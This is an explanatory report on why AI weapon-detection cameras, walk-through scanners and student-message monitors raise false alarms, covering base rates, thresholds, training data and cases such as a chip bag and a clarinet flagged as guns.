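# False alarms in AI threat detection: how harmless objects, jokes and play are mistaken for danger

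## What is a false alarm, and why are most alarms false when threats are rare?

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a high-school student after an AI camera system flagged him as a possible gunman while he was holding a bag of chips. *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that a Florida middle school went into lockdown that December because similar software flagged a clarinet as a gun. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes how officers in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl the same morning she typed an offensive joke to classmates in a school chat.

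Schools, concert venues, police forces and online platforms now use AI to search for danger at a scale that human staff could not cover. Gun-detection programs, such as those of Omnilert and ZeroEyes, search security video for visible firearms. Walk-through scanners, such as Evolv Express, sense concealed metal objects as people pass. Other programs scan students' messages, pick out gunshots from street noise, sort uploaded pictures or estimate who is likely to commit a crime. Each sends alerts, which are unchecked signals that it may have found a threat. The chips, the clarinet and the joke were benign lookalikes, harmless things that resemble what a detector is built to find. A false alarm is an alert, or a response to one, where there was no threat.

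### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each case a score. Camera software, for example, scores each frame by how closely it matches patterns found in sample pictures, many of which show people holding guns. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. Scanner makers call an adjustable threshold a sensitivity setting.

Suppose a detector gives a crumpled bag a score of 0.7 and a half-hidden pistol 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 flags the bag and misses the pistol. Lowering it to 0.5 catches the pistol, but also flags every phone, umbrella and shadow that scores between 0.5 and 0.65. Raising it to 0.8 stops the bag from being flagged but still misses the pistol. No threshold flags the pistol without also flagging the bag, because the software scored the bag higher. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on the tools that American courts use to predict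 violence, proves more generally that rescaling the scores without reordering them does not change the trade-off between catches and false alarms, so only a better detector can improve it.

Small changes to the threshold can greatly change the number of false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes an imaginary police system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. The score is the number of matches, which averages five for an innocent person. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 32,000 at a threshold of 10, about 226 at 15, and most likely nobody at 20. But a threshold of 20 would also miss every real offender who matches on 19 facts or fewer.

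### Why a rare threat means mostly false alarms

The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real threats that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real threats. Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats, which is what a guard or police officer responding to an alert most wants to know.

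A false positive rate of 4% means that 4 of every 100 harmless people set off the system, not that 4% of alerts are false, as readers easily assume. The share of alerts that are false depends on how many harmless people walk in for each armed one.

Suppose a scanner at a door has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%, and 1 entry in 100,000 involves a gun. Out of 10 million entries, 100 involve a gun, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,999,900 entries, which comes to 399,996 false alarms. So about 1 alert in 4,200 is real, even though the scanner classifies about 96% of all entries correctly. The table repeats the calculation for the same scanner in a place where guns are 100 times more common, and in a laboratory test where half of the cases involve a gun.

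| Out of 10 million entries | 1 gun per 100,000 entries | 1 gun per 1,000 entries | Laboratory test, half with guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a gun | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Guns flagged | 95 | 9,500 | 4,750,000 |
| Guns missed | 5 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Harmless entries flagged | 399,996 | 399,600 | 200,000 |
| Precision | 1 in 4,211 | 1 in 43 | 96% |
| Entries classified correctly | 96% | 96% | 95.5% |

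The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even a perfect detection rate would hardly help, because the scanner's precision would still be only about 1 in 4,000. Halving the false positive rate to 2% would raise precision to about 1 in 2,100. Pollanen's 2026 paper uses the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is about 24 for this scanner. For half of all alerts to be real at a base rate of 1%, the ratio has to reach 99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it has to reach 99,999, so the scanner could flag only about 1 in 105,000 harmless people.

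The numbers in the example are close to some real ones. TSA (2025), the US agency that screens air travellers, found 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million people in 2024, or 7.4 per million, which is somewhat rarer than 1 in 100,000. The false positive rate matches a trial of Evolv scanners in the New York subway, where 118 of 2,749 scans were false positives (4.29%), according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Finding no guns is little evidence of how well the scanners detect them, since at 1 gun per 100,000 riders, police would expect about 0.03 guns in that many scans.

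In schools the base rate is probably lower still. NCES's *Indicators of School Crime and Safety Report Release* (2024) gives 10 firearm possessions per 100,000 students for the whole 2021–22 school year. If each possession means a student brought a gun on one day, and a school year has about 180 days, then about 1 in 1.8 million student entries involves a gun, and the scanner's precision falls to about 1 in 76,000. This estimate is rough because schools can report only the guns they learn of. The base rate also depends on which weapons the school is looking for. In 2021, 3% of students in grades 9–12 said they had carried a weapon of some kind at school in the previous 30 days.

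The share of correct classifications doesn't show any of this. A gate that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99.999% of entries in the first column, far more than the working scanner, but would catch no guns. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise notes that a model of rare events can reach 99% accuracy without detecting one. Precision can also make a detector look better than it is, as the last column of the table shows. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detectors of rare events but warns that both can mislead when threats are more common in the test than in real life.

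Computer-security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published a paper on what he called the base-rate fallacy in software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false positive rate needs to be.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. The scanner in the first column narrows 10 million people to 400,000, and that smaller group carries 95 of the 100 guns. Searching someone in it is 24 times more likely to find a gun than searching someone at random. If a false alarm means only a ten-second look inside a backpack, a venue may well accept thousands of them for each gun found. If it brings armed officers, that many false alarms are much harder to defend. The sensible threshold depends on how bad a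 miss is compared with a false alarm.

### What harmless things share with threats

A lookalike sets off a detector because it shares with a threat some feature that the detector measures. For cameras, the obvious feature is shape. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) names gun-like objects in the background as a cause of false positives, and *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) adds phones, keys and wallets in people's hands. Gesture can matter as much. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the chips, caused the Baltimore County alert. The company had blamed the lighting on the bag. The Florida clarinet combined shape and gesture, since the student was holding it like a shouldered rifle.

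A laptop or ring binder can trigger a walk-through scanner, which doesn't use images, because the metal inside it resembles that of a weapon. Gunshot sensors respond to sound, so fireworks can trigger them.

Software that scans messages can raise false alarms when harmless text contains the same words as worrying messages. In Lawrence, Kansas, a student said that the program Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the phrase "mental health", and Lurye found that homework accounted for more than 200 of the district's false alarms. Harmless photos can also set off filters that look for banned images. The school called in members of a photography class after Gaggle flagged suspected nudity, but backup copies of the photos showed that the software was wrong.

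The last kind of lookalike is a person whose history resembles an offender's. Many court tools add up past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same rate of violence but police patrol one more heavily. People there, including those who will never hurt anyone, collect more entries on their records, so a tool that counts entries flags more of them by mistake. Pollanen proves that this lowers the best precision such a tool can reach for the heavily policed group. The proof uses a simplified model in which violent offenders in both groups have similar records, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

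### Three events with one name

People use "false alarm" for three events. The most common is a wrong alert, where the software flags something harmless and nothing more may happen. Baltimore County school staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought Omnilert's system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general's report.

A wrong alert can also get past human review, in which a person checks it before anyone acts on it. ZeroEyes employs trained reviewers, but its alert about the clarinet still reached the police.

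Finally, there is the wrong response, when police, a school or a platform acts although there is no threat. This can happen even after reviewers have dismissed an alert. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), safety staff had cancelled the chip-bag alert about ten minutes before the principal reported it to a school police officer. It can also happen when the software works as intended. The Tennessee girl did write the words that Gaggle flagged, but Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, criticized the response: "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment." The response can also be automatic, as in Lawrence, where software had already deleted the photography students' pictures from their online drives.

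The same incident can therefore be a failure or a success, depending on which event one counts. Omnilert called the Baltimore County alert a "false positive" but maintained that its system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology (2025). Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, went further about the clarinet. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," he told The Washington Post, arguing that it was better to send police than not to. A school that fears a shooting may reasonably agree with him about the response, but the alert was still false because the object was a clarinet.

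The choice of event also determines which measures can be calculated. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the Lawrence district in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Precision was therefore a little over one third for the reports that reached the district. The false positive rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many harmless messages the software scanned without flagging. Lawrence officials also credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

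### Toy guns and pretend threats

A gun-detection camera can mistake either a snack bag or a toy pistol for a real gun, but the toy is harder to rule out. A sharp picture shows the difference between a bag and a gun, so better training or a second look can correct the mistake, but a good replica may look exactly like a real gun. In CBS News' *How replica guns are getting Americans killed*, Jim Balthazar, a retired federal firearms agent, compared a pellet gun modelled on a Glock with the real pistol and said it would be "superhuman" to tell them apart during an encounter with a suspect. Since 1989 federal law has required bright markings on toy and imitation guns, but it exempts traditional BB, paintball and pellet guns. Americans bought more than 12 million BB and pellet guns in 2023.

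When a camera flags a replica gun that looks real, the alarm may be false. Changing the alarm threshold does not help, because a replica that looks the same as a real gun gets the same score, and the image does not show whether either can fire a bullet.

Police officers face the same limit, which is why a replica can be dangerous to the person holding it. CBS News counted at least 320 people whom police shot and killed while they held replica guns between 2014 and 2024, 19 of them minors. One was a 14-year-old who brought a pellet rifle to a middle school in Mount Horeb, Wisconsin, in May 2024. Replicas can also be used in crimes. For *Toy Guns* (1990), the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed larger American police departments about crimes committed with imitation guns and about officers who had mistaken imitations for real guns. In August 2025 Denver police killed a man who they alleged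 had drawn a replica revolver. It was loaded with live ammunition that it could not fire, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver police shot two men holding non-lethal guns in span of days* (2025).

The same difficulty arises with language, because a joke about killing can use exactly the same words as a real plan. The difference lies in the speaker's intention and the surrounding conversation, which the law does not always take into account. ProPublica describes two Tennessee laws that took effect before the same school year. One requires a school to expel a student only if its investigation finds a threat "valid", a word the law does not define. The other requires police to bring felony charges for threats of any kind, credible or not. An alert about a student's joke can therefore be a correct detection for the police and a false alarm for the school.

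Precision depends on what counts as a threat. The New York subway scanners found 12 knives and gave 118 false positives, and the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket tools that riders may carry. About 9% of the alerts were real if every knife counts as a threat, and none were if only guns count.

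## Why does a camera mistake a bag of chips or a clarinet for a gun?

Many gun-detection programs have a single category, "gun" or "weapon", and treat everything else in the picture as background. Such a program scores how much an object resembles a gun without identifying what the object is, so a shiny bag of chips in a half-closed hand can score highly.

### From video frame to alert

Omnilert's software takes still pictures, called frames, from a school's existing cameras and searches them for people and nearby objects, according to The Banner. An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around anything that might be a gun and gives each box a score.

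Early gun detectors were slow. Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017), in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, built what they believed was the first gun alarm based on deep learning, in which a neural network learns visual patterns from labelled examples. One version moved a small window across the picture 60 pixels at a time and scored the contents at each stop, which took 1.5 seconds per picture. A faster version used a network to propose a limited number of promising regions and scored only those. Most newer systems use YOLO, a family of detectors that predict all the boxes around objects and their scores in one pass.

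The software then compares each score with the threshold. *What is Omnilalert* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff review any detection above the threshold before passing it to the school, along with video and enlarged images of the suspected weapon. ZeroEyes' reviewers check images at the company's headquarters, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*.

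In a large school district, such software has many chances to be wrong. Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras, according to Maryland's inspector general for education. If the software examined one frame per second from each camera, day and night, it would examine about 821 million frames a day. Before any human review, wrongly flagging one frame in a million would produce about 821 false alarms a day.

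Omnilert's software seems to make fewer than one error per million frames. The inspector general found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that the district still received thousands of alerts in two years. If "thousands" means 5,000, the software flagged about 125,000 objects, or 171 a day. If it also checked one frame per second from each of the 9,500 cameras, it flagged roughly one object for every 4.8 million frames. Both assumptions are guesses, so the estimate is rough, but it shows how a detector can be wrong extremely rarely and still keep reviewers busy. Reviewing 171 images a day is easy compared with watching 9,500 cameras, which nobody could do without such software.

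Designers can reduce the number of flags by requiring an object to be detected in several frames. Olmos and colleagues' system raises an alarm only after five detections in a row, and in 27 of 30 test scenes with guns it did so within 0.2 seconds. The rule helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were unrelated, because a student who holds a bag oddly in one frame is usually still holding it that way in the next. With unrelated errors, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 frame in 1,000 would produce 821,000 false flags a day in Baltimore County, but five in a row only about once in 3,300 years.

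The requirement therefore works best against brief false detections. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested it on a video detector for fire and smoke. In 25 harmless clips, it cut false alarms from 13 to 1, and the detector missed only 1 of 24 clips with real fire or smoke. They use the same requirement in their weapon detector, but measured its effect only for fire and smoke. In their licence-plate reader, voting across frames corrected occasional misreadings but couldn't help when the software misread a plate in almost every frame. A bag that looks like a gun for several seconds is a similar problem.

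### Guns a few pixels wide

Guns are much harder to find in security video than people. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines 7,767 images from two collections of staged scenes and one of real robberies and shootings. In the real footage, handguns measured 16 pixels on average, compared with 79 for people. The holder's hand often covers most of the gun, leaving only the barrel visible as a thin rectangle, and a phone can look much the same at that size.

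They trained five detectors and graded them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the guns and draws fewer wrong boxes. The table gives the range of scores across the five, first with training images from the same collection as the test images, then with training images only from the other two collections.

| Test images | Average handgun size | Score after training on the same collection | Score after training on the other two |
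|---|---|---|---|
| Staged crime scenes, many locations | 25 pixels | 86.8–91.7 | 47.8–61.2 |
| Mock attack, three cameras | 47 pixels | 36.5–48.9 | 15.9–27.3 |
| Real robberies and shootings | 16 pixels | 43.4–57.4 | 3.7–11.7 |

The last column is closer to what a school buys, since the vendor has trained the software on footage from other places. Detectors trained only on staged scenes failed almost completely on footage of real crimes. Poor video explains some of the failure, because the real footage was only 320 by 240 pixels and the detectors also became worse at finding people in it. The researchers also had only a few thousand training images, far fewer than some vendors use.

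The vendor ZeroEyes describes the same difficulty in *World-Class Gun Detection Is Not a Checkbox*, which presents a scene with a firearm that is "small, black-on-black, and easy to overlook". The company adds that clothing, hands and crowds hide guns, and that some guns appear only as reflections in glass.

A detector has to accept weak evidence to catch partly hidden guns, which leads to more false alarms. For *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology lowered its detector's threshold to catch such guns.

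### Hands, poses and backgrounds

A neural network can learn to associate guns with anything that often appears with them in its training pictures. When Olmos and colleagues examined the mistakes of one of their early classifiers, they found that most of its false positives involved a white background. Most of the training pictures had one, and the network had come to treat it as part of the pistol. Hands are also common in pictures of guns, so a gripping hand could make a false alarm more likely.

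Some researchers deliberately combine the appearance of an object with the person's pose, which their software estimates by locating joints such as elbows and wrists. The method in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* found guns that distance, poor light or an obstruction would otherwise have hidden. It also avoided false positives elsewhere in the picture by examining only the areas around people's hands. In an example from the Rochester team, a detector flagged a student's book as a gun until it had pose information.

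Pose helps less when someone holds a harmless object as they would hold a gun. The Rochester team's first detector, which did not use pose, flagged a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer, which people grip and point much like a pistol. The final system declares a threat when a detected gun is close enough to a hand, for example within half the width of its box. That rule would prevent a false alarm over a gun-shaped mark on a wall, but not over a phone the detector has mistaken for a gun, because the phone is in someone's hand.

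### The chip bag at Kenwood High School

Omnilert and the inspector general disagree about how much the bag itself mattered in the Baltimore County alert. In Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* (2025), Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blames the lighting, the bag's colouring and "the way it was being held". The inspector general blamed the hand rather than the chips, and found that the student, Taki Allen, held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Four students who sued Omnilert, the county and school officials in November 2026 allege that the software flagged the bag as a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

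These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The company and the inspector general both mention the way he held the object, and Matthews reports that the inspector general also listed its reflective properties. So the system most likely mistook the object for a gun because it was small and shiny and stuck out of his hand at hip height, where people often carry a pistol.

How much each feature contributed is unknown. A detector produces a box and a score, but no reason for either. To find the cause, an investigator could rerun the same frame with the bag blanked out, then with the bag in place but the hand at another angle, and compare the scores. None of these accounts mentions such a test. If the shiny packaging was mostly responsible, more training pictures of snack bags might help prevent a repeat. If the hand was, a wallet or phone at the same angle could have caused the same alert.

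Matthews also reports an allegation in the lawsuit that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Even if it did, that doesn't mean nine out of ten images with that score show a gun, because guns are usually far more common in training pictures than in schools.

### The clarinet in Florida

The Florida student resembled a gunman in more ways. Besides holding the clarinet like a rifle, he wore camouflage and a tactical vest, according to a police report that WKMG News 6 obtained. He had come to Lawton Chiles Middle School in a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day.

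A clarinet is a long, dark tube, so it looks something like a rifle barrel even when it isn't held like a rifle. ZeroEyes' software searches for objects that look like weapons, which suggests that the clarinet and its position triggered the alert. The costume may have mattered more to the person who checked the image, since a vest and camouflage would make a rifle seem more plausible. No published test separates the effect of the clarinet and its position from that of the costume.

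Pose information would probably have made this mistake more likely, because the student was holding his clarinet as one would hold a rifle. A detector can use pose to clear a student with a book, since people rarely hold books like guns. But a detector that ignored this student would also risk ignoring someone with a real rifle that the camera saw poorly. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, defended the alert on similar grounds, telling WKMG News 6 that "it wasn't a child in street clothes" and that ZeroEyes had done its job. The school asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, but its message did not mention the costume.

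### Training detectors on harmless objects

An obvious remedy is to show the network harmless objects during training. Olmos and colleagues compared several training sets on 304 test images with pistols and 304 without.

| Training pictures | Pistols found | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of weapon, from pistols to tanks, and assorted other objects | 32 | 191 |
| Pistols only, plus backgrounds that included hands holding phones and pens | 98 | 11 |
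| Pistols and 27 other categories | 85 | 5 |
| Pistols and 101 other categories | 97 | 6 |
| 3,000 pictures of pistols in varied scenes, with a region-proposing detector | 304 | 57 |

False positives fell from 191 to 11 when the training pictures included hands holding phones and pens. The drop can't be attributed to those pictures alone, because the researchers also stopped training the network on tanks and other weapons. Versions that flagged images sparingly still missed about two thirds of the pistols. The last version found all of them but also flagged 57 of the 304 harmless images, or almost 19%. The researchers chose it for their alarm and required five detections in a row to limit false alarms.

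Researchers later built an image collection for this problem called SOHAS (small objects handled similarly). Its 5,858 images show pistols, knives and four harmless objects: smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards. Dumitru and Spînu combined it with 8,478 images of weapons from another source. They kept the pictures of harmless objects but removed their labels, so the training process penalized the network whenever it detected a weapon in one.

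Their detector reached a precision of 94.3% and a detection rate of 90.2% on new images. They credit the harmless pictures for the high precision, but report no results for the same detector without them, so the size of the benefit is unclear. About four in five of the 2,191 test images showed a weapon. Far fewer images would in a school, so precision there would be much lower.

Many training sets contain few harmless objects that look like guns. The Rochester team used 9,500 images and listed only 50 of them as benign. The final detector scored 0.98 out of 1 for average precision, but such a score mainly reflects how well the detector finds guns in pictures of guns, and gives little idea of how often it would flag a phone or a clarinet.

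### A second look by software

Another approach is to have a different program check the detector's findings. Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video*, put a small detector inside the camera and used a server to help reduce its false positives. *MULTICAST* (2021) proposed several levels of confirmation before an alarm. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) first uses one model to pick out whole videos that appear to contain a gun, then runs a detector on only those videos to locate the weapon. The detector therefore skips most harmless footage, but it can't find a gun in a video that the first model wrongly ruled out.

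The newest designs add a vision-language model, a program that can describe a picture in words. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) combines a weapon detector with two rounds of analysis by such a model. The model takes context into account and produces a written report for security staff instead of just a box. This could help with lookalikes because a vision-language model can recognize many kinds of object besides guns, and might identify a clarinet or a snack bag. But it can't add detail the camera didn't record. If the object is a dark smudge 16 pixels wide, the model has to rely on the person's pose, clothes and surroundings, and in the Florida case all of these except the school corridor suggested a rifle.

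### Where vendors get their training pictures

Real footage of armed people in schools is scarce, so vendors make their own. *Draw a Gun, Trigger an Algorithm*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two methods. Omnilert used video-game simulations, scenes from action films and thousands of hours of video of employees holding toy or real guns. Arcarithm, a company in Alabama, photographed guns in front of a green screen and pasted them into scenes such as offices. It made 30,000 to 50,000 images for each of ten popular rifles and handguns, up to half a million in total.

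ZeroEyes also stages scenes, including unusual camera angles, and doesn't train directly on its customers' footage. It argues that training on that footage would bias the software toward particular buildings and cameras. The *CCTV-Gun* results support that concern, since every detector did worse on unfamiliar footage, but they also show that training on staged scenes may not prepare software for real ones.

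A company can stage photographs of the same pistol in hundreds of positions and lighting conditions, but it can't list everything students might carry or how they might hold it. Customer footage would contain many of those objects, but using it would introduce the bias that ZeroEyes describes and reduce students' privacy. ZeroEyes says its staff study false positives to improve the system. This should gradually fill some of the gaps, although a new lookalike usually has to cause a mistake before anyone knows to add it. The DeepLearning.AI article mentions a system in New York state schools that mistook broom handles for guns.

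If Omnilert labelled the toy guns in its videos of employees as guns, which would be natural since they stand in for real ones, its software learned to flag toys. That makes sense for a vendor that doesn't want to miss a real pistol, but it also means that an alert about a toy gun can be an intended result of the training.

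## Why do walk-through scanners stop laptops, binders and water bottles?

Gun-detection cameras can find only guns that are in view. To find hidden ones, schools and venues use walk-through scanners, which sense metal through clothes and bags. A scanner probably would not have reacted to the chip bag at Kenwood High School, because the bag's metal layer is extremely thin. But scanners often flag laptops, which cameras are much less likely to mistake for guns. Here, a false alarm is any alert set off by a harmless object, whether or not a search followed.

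### What the gate senses

Evolv (2025) says its Express scanner uses extremely low-frequency radio waves, similar to those in the anti-theft gates at shop doors. An antenna in such a gate creates a weak magnetic field that keeps changing direction. The field passes through cloth, paper and skin almost unchanged, but in metal it drives small loops of electric current called eddy currents. These currents create their own magnetic field, which the gate's sensors detect. Steel also becomes magnetized, which distorts the antenna's field.

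The strength and timing of the response depend on the metal. Eddy currents last longer in a thick bar than in foil, steel responds differently from aluminium, and a rod's response changes with the direction it points. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), written when Ferguson was a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes Express as detecting the size, shape and composition of hidden objects.

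Waves at these frequencies are many kilometres long, so they can't trace an object's outline as light does. The sensors get only a limited set of measurements, in which a steel barrel and a steel bottle may look much alike. A ring binder has steel rings on a steel spine, an umbrella has a metal shaft and ribs, and a laptop has hinges, a battery and metal plates. In a full school bag, the responses of several such objects overlap. The scanner's camera doesn't help tell them apart, because Evolv uses it to show guards where to search a visitor.

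Software then compares the response with the patterns, or signatures, of known objects. Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, claimed to have signatures for all the guns, bombs and large tactical knives in the world, according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). Even a complete collection wouldn't prevent false alarms, because a harmless object can have nearly the same signature as a weapon. It also wouldn't help detect a threat that contains no metal. In an email that The Intercept obtained, an aviation security manager in Oakland wrote that an Evolv scanner would not react to someone carrying a brick of the explosive C4.

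### Is it just a metal detector?

An ordinary walk-through metal detector uses the same physics. In its simplest form, it sounds an alarm whenever the response is strong enough, whatever kind of object caused it. Evolv has long said that Express is a weapons detector, not a metal detector. The FTC's complaint against the company, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, called this "solely a marketing distinction" because Express detects only metal and harmless metal can set it off.

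The surveillance-industry publication IPVM tested part of the claim in *How Metal Detectors Can Perform Like Evolv At 90% Lower Price*. It bought conventional detectors from CEIA and Garrett and adjusted their settings so that they reliably ignored keys and phones while still catching larger weapons. But the detectors continued to raise false alarms over laptops, water bottles and umbrellas, as Evolv's scanners do. Ignoring keys and phones is therefore fairly easy and doesn't require AI. Evolv (2026) still uses them as its examples of everyday items that Express can distinguish from threats, citing its own tests and others it commissioned.

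The same objects set off different scanners in different places. The University of Georgia's *Weapons Detection Screening Nuisance Alarms* (2025) warns visitors that glasses cases, mint tins, metal card holders, cameras, laptops, chargers and umbrellas can cause alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that binders, laptops, umbrellas and glasses cases caused the most alerts in the first days of screening in Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, and that a makeup compact and a bundle of pipe cleaners for an art project also set off the gates.

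### What a higher setting costs

Raising a scanner's sensitivity lowers its threshold, so it finds more weapons but also stops more laptops. Evolv's sensitivity settings run from A to G. In a 2026 sales document, Evolv gives alert rates for one school, which at first sent students through the Express scanner with their bags and later sent the bags through a separate X-ray machine. Evolv estimated some of the rates from the school's data because the school had not run every setting continuously.

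| Sensitivity level | Share of entries flagged, bags carried through | Share of entries flagged, bags X-rayed separately |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

Since real weapons are so rare, nearly all of these alerts must have been false alarms. The jump from D to E suggests that many ordinary school bags score just below the threshold at D. The 5% would have been higher if students had not already been passing their laptops round the gate. Separating the bags may not explain the whole improvement, because the last column leaves out the X-ray machine's own alerts and the school had changed to a newer model of Express by then.

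Daniel Castagna, superintendent of the Chartiers Valley district near Pittsburgh, says a high school may have to admit 1,000 students through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). If all of them carried bags through the scanner over 25 minutes, level D would flag two students a minute, which a few guards could handle. Level F would flag 17 a minute, which would be too many for them.

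Evolv argues that false alerts are evidence that the scanner is looking for weapons, and that a system tuned to ignore laptops may also miss some weapons. That is a fair description of the trade-off, but the table covers only false alerts. To choose between D and F, a school would also need to know what share of guns and knives the scanner finds at each level, which the document doesn't give.

### The stabbing in Utica

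In October 2022 a 17-year-old student carried a knife through an Evolv scanner at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. The FTC says the blade was seven inches long, while BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the knife was more than nine inches long. The district had recently spent about $4 million on scanners for 13 schools.

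The FTC says school officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. According to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, this was double the earlier rate, which must have been about 25%. "False alarm rate" almost certainly means here that the scanner flagged about half of the people who had no weapon. If it meant the share of alerts that were false, half of all alerts would have been real weapons, which is very unlikely in a school. At that rate, staff have to search so many bags that the scanner saves them little work.

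The Intercept gives a different order of events. It reports that a law enforcement officer had walked through the scanner twice with a service revolver at a parents' night earlier that month without setting it off. The district contacted Evolv, which told it to choose the highest sensitivity. The scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb, but did not alert on the day of the stabbing. If this order is right, the knife got through at the highest setting, and raising the sensitivity would not have solved the problem. The accounts could both be true if the district used different settings in different schools, or lowered the sensitivity again before the stabbing.

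Knives are hard for the scanners to pick out because they contain much less metal than most guns, and less than many things in a school bag. According to the FTC, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but warned customers that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. Utica spent another $250,000 to replace the scanners in its high schools. Evolv told ABC News that its platform has a proven ability to detect a wide variety of threats, and it broadly denied the allegations in the injured student's lawsuit.

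Scanners can also produce many false alarms when there is no such emergency. In Dorchester County, Maryland, Evolv's system raised 250 false alarms for every real hit between September 2021 and June 2022, according to records that IPVM obtained and The Intercept reported. The school district nonetheless told The Intercept that the system played an important role in safety and that the district planned to expand its use.

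### Getting the laptop out of the way

Evolv advertised that visitors could walk through without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets", as Ferguson quotes it. Many schools now ask students to do some of these things. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads so that staff can see what is setting off the sensors, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). The Granite district in Utah sends Chromebooks along a conveyor. In Ambridge, Pennsylvania, the school district told parents not to let their children bring metal objects and no longer allows binders with metal rings, CBS News reported.

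These measures reduce false alarms because the scanner no longer examines the objects that cause them. Staff or another machine must check those objects instead. Staff can recognize a Chromebook held overhead, and an X-ray machine can show what is inside a bag. But a union official told The Philadelphia Inquirer in November 2024 that students at one Philadelphia school put computers, metal lunch boxes and other items on a table beside the gate and picked them up without a search. A pistol in one of those lunch boxes would have bypassed the scanner.

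Other schools let students remove an item and try again. In Upper Darby, students whose bags set off the gate a second time went to a separate area to be searched, and about 15 were sitting in the auditorium when a reporter visited. In Hemet, California, some students walked through two or three times, which slowed the queue. An Evolv customer manager advised the district to avoid repeat scans unless necessary, and told staff they only needed to clear the threat, not to work out what had set off the scanner.

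That advice is sensible if the search is thorough. The scanner raises one alert for the whole bag, so if a guard stops searching after finding a laptop, a gun in the same bag can get through. Evolv said its scanner had correctly flagged a student's backpack in Ambridge but that the district had not found the gun inside.

Extra staff can cost more than the equipment. Granite's scanners cost $70,000 a year on a four-year lease, while the security staff to run them cost $250,000 a year. One parent told KSL that her children were sometimes late to class because of the queue. The FTC observed that diverting harmless items by hand makes the system more like a traditional, cheaper metal detector.

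Schools can still have good reasons to accept these false alarms. Granite called its scanners an effective deterrent and reported a strong correlation between their arrival and a fall in weapons on campus, although a correlation can't rule out other causes. Blad reports that in March 2026 Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector at a high school found a loaded handgun in his backpack, which a detector that ignored every cluttered bag might have missed.

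### The Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield

CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, hoped to avoid the queue. Its system, Wi-AI, uses small sensors near school doors to detect hidden weapons as students walk in normally, and alerts selected staff if it finds one.

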